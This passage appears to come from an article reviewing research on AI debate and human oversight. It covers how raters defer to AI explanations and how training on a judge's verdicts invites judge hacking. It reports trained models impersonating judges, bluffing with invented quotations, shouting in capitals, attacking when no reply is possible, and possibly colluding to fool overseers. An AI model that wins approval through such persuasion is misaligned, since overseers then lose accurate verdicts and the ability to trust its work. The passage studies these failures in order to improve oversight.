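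Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps once the judge is above a "capabilities threshold", which varies by subject. This can't simply be a threshold for solving the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the coding problems and gained almost nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the team's paper on these results, finds that raw ability doesn't predict which judges benefit. It proposes that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says rather than summarise it.

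To be useful, a critic's remarks must be relevant, meaning that they contain something the judge doesn't already know, and comprehensible, meaning that the judge is able and willing to check them. Both conditions failed when gpt-oss-20B judged coding problems. Its critic was no better than it was at spotting errors. In samples of its correct verdicts, the researchers found that gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution for itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Qwen3.5-35B did so in 98% of debates. The data can't show which condition matters more, because the paper has only five pairings and both conditions failed together wherever debate failed.

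Even the judges that checked may not have been very independent of the critic. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it judged correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. We would expect some drop, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from the critic's better judgement, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" it.

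The critic's opening remarks accounted for nearly all the benefit. In the pairings where debate helped on code and logic, removing the later speeches left 94 to 99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged. The solutions being debated were short enough to read, so the experiment doesn't test debates that narrow a huge argument to one step. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 14 percentage points to 7 when Qwen3.5-122B was debating.

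One reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often and the measure penalises lopsided verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed smaller gains, of 2.5 to 11 points, in the same five cases. The reader also objected that because the critic is free to agree, the setup is a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. No one in these experiments had a reason to defend a solution they knew to be wrong, so the results show how judges use help from an honest critic.

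### Evidence, reasons or verdicts

Human overseers can also defer too easily. Shah and colleagues warn that a person "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always accept it, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested what to show people instead.

Jain and colleagues had human raters and an AI fact-checker judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided raters reached 71.3%. To test whether the AI could still help people with those 280 sentences, the researchers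 gave separate groups of raters different parts of its output.

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | None clear | None clear |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | None clear |
| The AI's verdict alone | Better | None clear |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
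| Two full explanations with opposite verdicts | None clear | None clear |

Only the selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The full explanation helped most when the AI was right, bringing raters' accuracy to 86%, but misled them enough when it was wrong to cancel the benefit. With the quotations, the AI found relevant material and left the conclusion to the person. For the login change, the AI would point the reviewer to the two decisive log entries without saying whether the change is safe.

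The pair of opposing explanations was a debate with one turn per side and no replies. It protected raters from the AI's errors but gave them no measurable help, perhaps because they ignored the explanations. The software also guaranteed that the quotations came from the web pages cited, an advantage that many kinds of evidence lack.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two sources, using the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of raters when it wasn't. The combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% when raters saw the quotations, better than the AI alone. But by a later round, raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full explanation with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than no help at all. So what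 was comprehensible to this pool of raters changed as they gained experience.

### Fewer corrections despite similar accuracy

An average can hide the loss of the judgements that make a human overseer useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 416 raters and 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI and recognising unsafe plans. Groups of three raters voted on each answer, either unaided or with one of two kinds of help. In one, the AI offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, it split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

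| Help | Raters' accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | The same, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts by Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time, so neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. But for every 1,000 questions, unaided raters correctly answered about 127 that Sonnet got wrong, while raters who saw its suggestions correctly answered only about 71. The raters who saw suggestions made up most of the difference on questions Sonnet got right. These comparisons between conditions aren't a controlled test of cause and effect, but the pattern is the same for both methods.

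In the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was correct, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the correct one. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so presumably they found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

Splitting the task should have made each part easier to judge, which is an assumption behind the case for locally comprehensible arguments. But on questions about world cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly looked over its answers. Being able to check a step doesn't protect people if the way the task is presented encourages them to accept the step unchecked. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, and giving them evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did.

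Unaided raters and Sonnet made different enough mistakes that picking the correct answer whenever either gave it would have yielded 78% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to get closer to 78% by using the confidence of people and models to decide whose answer to accept. Across 260 combinations of dataset, method and confidence measure, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points worse than always relying on the better source, human or AI. Confidence had been a good guide for DeepMind's fact-checker, but on this wider range of tasks it rarely identified the cases where the human was right and the AI was wrong.

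## Whether training on a judge's verdict rewards truth or persuasion

A reviewer who wrongly approves one code change lets in one flaw. If developers use the reviewer's verdicts as a training reward, the mistake also affects later changes, because training makes an AI more likely to repeat whatever earned approval. The AI may learn to sound clear and relevant without being right. This is an example of what researchers call judge hacking, in which an AI wins approval by exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

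Judge hacking doesn't require an intention to deceive. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of the coding agent's sound changes, 10% of its obviously flawed ones, and 95% of flawed ones that come with a reassuring summary. The last kind is rare at first. A simple model of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate in every round, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Sound | Obviously flawed | Flawed but reassuring | Approval rate |
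|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 54% |
| 2 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 80% |
| 10 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 82% |
| 20 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 88% |
| 40 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 95% |

Training helps at first because it removes the obvious flaws. After that, the approval rate keeps rising while the share of changes that are sound collapses, so a company that saw only the approval rate would have no reason to stop training.

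### Early experiments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's preferences. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic rewards in place of human approval. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

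Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so people relied on tests they wrote themselves, and the wrong programs often passed those tests. On the reading questions, people found the trained models' invented evidence more convincing.

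These results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

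In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether an opponent changes what a model learns. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates against copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. They also trained a consultant, which had no opponent. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time until the researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

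Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but consultancy training didn't. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and repeated itself more. Debaters that did well with the fine-tuned judge also did well with a different one (correlation of 0.98), while for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

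The debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. The judge benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate would train an AI to give better answers of its own.

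### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model gives the verdicts. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, because a developer who had correct answers for training wouldn't need a judge.

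Each debate went as follows.

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge, a smaller model that stays the same throughout training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob's is the rest. If she gets six votes, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25.

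Alice and Bob can both reason privately first, but the judge sees only their finished text. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline, the judge rewarded Alice without hearing from Bob.

| Source of the reward | Alice's highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
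| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and training on correct answers, or 45%. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate how certain it is by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

They consider what happened later in training more important. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising, as in the simple model above, whereas with Bob her accuracy levelled off near its peak. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then loses them.

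To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the corresponding numbers for incorrect solutions. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 5 of the 25 incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.63. If Alice's writing later leads it to accept 73 correct and 20 incorrect ones, its accuracy falls only from 85% to 78%, but its MCC falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without Bob and held up for much longer with him.

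### What Alice and Bob learned

Without Bob, Alice learned to write remarks in her solutions as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem was to count the possible typing orders after lunch for a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch. Each of the first seven letters is then either typed already or still waiting, which gives 2⁷, or 128, orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the waiting letters. Including those cases gives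 the correct answer, 704. Alice's solution included lines such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", although there was no Bob in that run. The judge repeated her assumption and accepted 128.

With Bob in the debate, Alice stopped impersonating people, though she still took shortcuts. Some of Bob's critiques helped the judge. In one debate, Alice claimed to have found the minimum value of an expression. Bob explained in under 100 words that the variables could never produce that value, and the judge checked this and ruled against her. In other debates, he complained about harmless ambiguities in the question. In most runs, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting them.

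Bob also learned to hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew very long and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even with the limit, Bob used bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

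When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made up for much of this, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

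Kenton and colleagues asked Alice to write her solutions in short, numbered steps, which should have made them easier to check. Without Bob, this format led to lower accuracy and a faster decline than ordinary prose. They suspect that it took effort away from the mathematics. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a readable layout does not protect the reader when the AI trains against them.

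They also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers. He became reasonably good at telling Alice's right solutions from her wrong ones when they rewarded him for reaching the right verdict himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to it. They think the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. So a critic can recognize a wrong solution and still struggle to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong.

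The rules made the judge's task harder than in the original theory. Alice won if her final answer was right, even if her reasoning was flawed. So a judge who agreed with Bob that Alice had made a mistake might still have to solve the problem to know whether her answer was wrong. In a recursive debate, the judge would need to settle only the disputed step.

Judge hacking may also generalize more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth of the training problems, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because the same trick can work on every question, while each problem may need different mathematics.

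### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, published in July 2026. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and the judge decided whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic then responded before the judge decided.

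The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on correct answers. But in the longer debates, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In some debates it agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

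A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still be useful for training. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions then receive four times as much reward on average, so training favours them. But a reviewer who relied on the same verdicts to decide which code changes to accept would reject most of the correct ones.

The experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Wells and colleagues report results from a single random seed, so they don't show whether the pattern would recur with different random choices in training. They also put more work into the instructions for debate than those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning, which makes the experiment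 less realistic.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic speaks last and gains whenever the judge rejects a solution. They suggest penalising the critic if the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. It is an open question whether these changes would work or only lead the critic to a subtler trick.

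### Choosing the most persuasive of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training the debaters. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged each debate, and the researchers studied what would happen if each side picked its most successful attempt from a small random sample.

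If a debater draws n attempts at random, with replacement, from a pool of N and uses the one the judge likes best, the chance that it uses the attempt ranked r (where N is the best) is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. As n increases, the proposer optimises harder against the judge. The critic can likewise choose the critique that makes the judge doubt the solution most.

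The researchers used 28 coding questions, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On coding questions without a critic, picking the solutions the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic stopped the decline. Longer debates were usually more resistant to judge hacking. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on coding and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

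A critic that picked the most damaging of ten critiques protected the proposer's accuracy no measurably better than one that wrote a single ordinary critique. This is awkward for debate, because the usual argument for it is that the critic gets better as the proposer does. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive, because the questions may have been too easy and selecting a few extreme critiques from a small pool makes the estimates noisy. In a follow-up analysis, seeing more critiques did help, mostly because averaging made the judge's scores more reliable. Choosing the harshest critiques added little extra benefit.

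Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic, and they call training the two together essential. The two results may be compatible. A proposer that picks from ten attempts is unlikely to discover a trick that a fixed critic always misses, but one that trains for thousands of debates has many chances to find such a trick and can reuse it on every question. Arcadia Alignment lists as a limitation that best-of-N selection can't show a trick spreading from one question to another.

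One of its sample debates also shows that a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict for the wrong reason. A program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The critic tested a network with a centre joined to two ends, for which the program's formula gives 6 moves. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and failed to sway the judge. In a stronger one, it put the true number at 4, and the judge became certain that the program was wrong.

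The true number is 5. The first move reaches one end, and the second returns to the centre. If E is the average number of further moves needed to reach the other end, then half the time it takes one move, and half the time the walker goes to the old end, comes back and starts again:

E = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + E), so E = 3

The critic correctly said that the program was wrong, but it made an arithmetic error of its own. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. If the critic's reward had depended only on the verdict, it would have received full reward despite the false calculation.

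### Who still has to understand the argument

In the original proposal, a person judged the debate and had to understand whatever the debaters ended up disputing. Arnesen and colleagues replaced that person with a model trained on human verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues used a general-purpose model with written instructions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard Bob's critique and any later replies.

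The critique therefore has to be comprehensible only to the judge, and only during training. In the login case, the coding agent might take part in thousands of debates about other code changes before it writes this one. The reviewer would then get the 6,000 lines and whatever explanation the agent included, with no critic to point out that none of the tests resets a password. The researchers did instruct Alice to make her solutions easy for the judge to follow, which could also help people, but they didn't test whether it does.

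Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the design on practical grounds. Much of what people want from an AI, such as maintainable code or good research, can't be scored automatically, and people can't score it quickly enough when a single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to train the next generation of models on verdicts from today's models, and they see debate as a way to make those verdicts more accurate. A coding agent that learns it can earn reward by altering its tests might become more willing to cheat in general. A critic that points out the altered tests during training could prevent this.

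They also don't mind if Bob lies. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the best case he can whether or not his client is guilty. Alice has to write a solution that survives his attack, and her solution is the only part anyone will use. This worked in their experiment, where Alice became more accurate while Bob shouted at the judge.

The word limit protects the judge from irrelevant text, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that it may also stop Bob from making substantive criticisms. He can say in 20 words that a password reset leaves old sessions open, but he might need 500 to explain a flaw in how six files interact. A judge that saw only the first 100 might reasonably side with Alice. Training would then penalise only the flaws that are quick to explain, and might even favour the others if they made Alice's work look better.

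People still write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the design. To do this, they need to understand how the judge goes wrong, even if they understand few of Alice's answers. They could easily see the judge's mistakes in mathematics, because they had the correct answers and Bob's capital letters were hard to miss. They would have no accuracy curve for research advice or code quality. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. That could work in experiments with small models, but developers training their most capable model would have nothing stronger to use.

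Auditors could also miss collusion. Debate depends on both AIs trying to win, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that already misaligned AIs could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training early, while the models have no such tendency. They did not test a model that had learned to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, Alice soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test.

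It is also unclear how far results with model judges apply to people. Humans may respond to debate differently from weak models, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates. If so, experiments with weak model judges could understate how much debate would help a human overseer, and a developer who replaced people with such models would lose some of that benefit.

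That paper also proposes using several judges, and cites theoretical work suggesting that a varied jury could reduce judge hacking. Suppose a critic's trick fools each of three judges 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools a majority about 10% of the time. But if the judges are models trained on similar data, the same bold type may affect all their verdicts, and the trick would then work as often on the jury as on a single judge.
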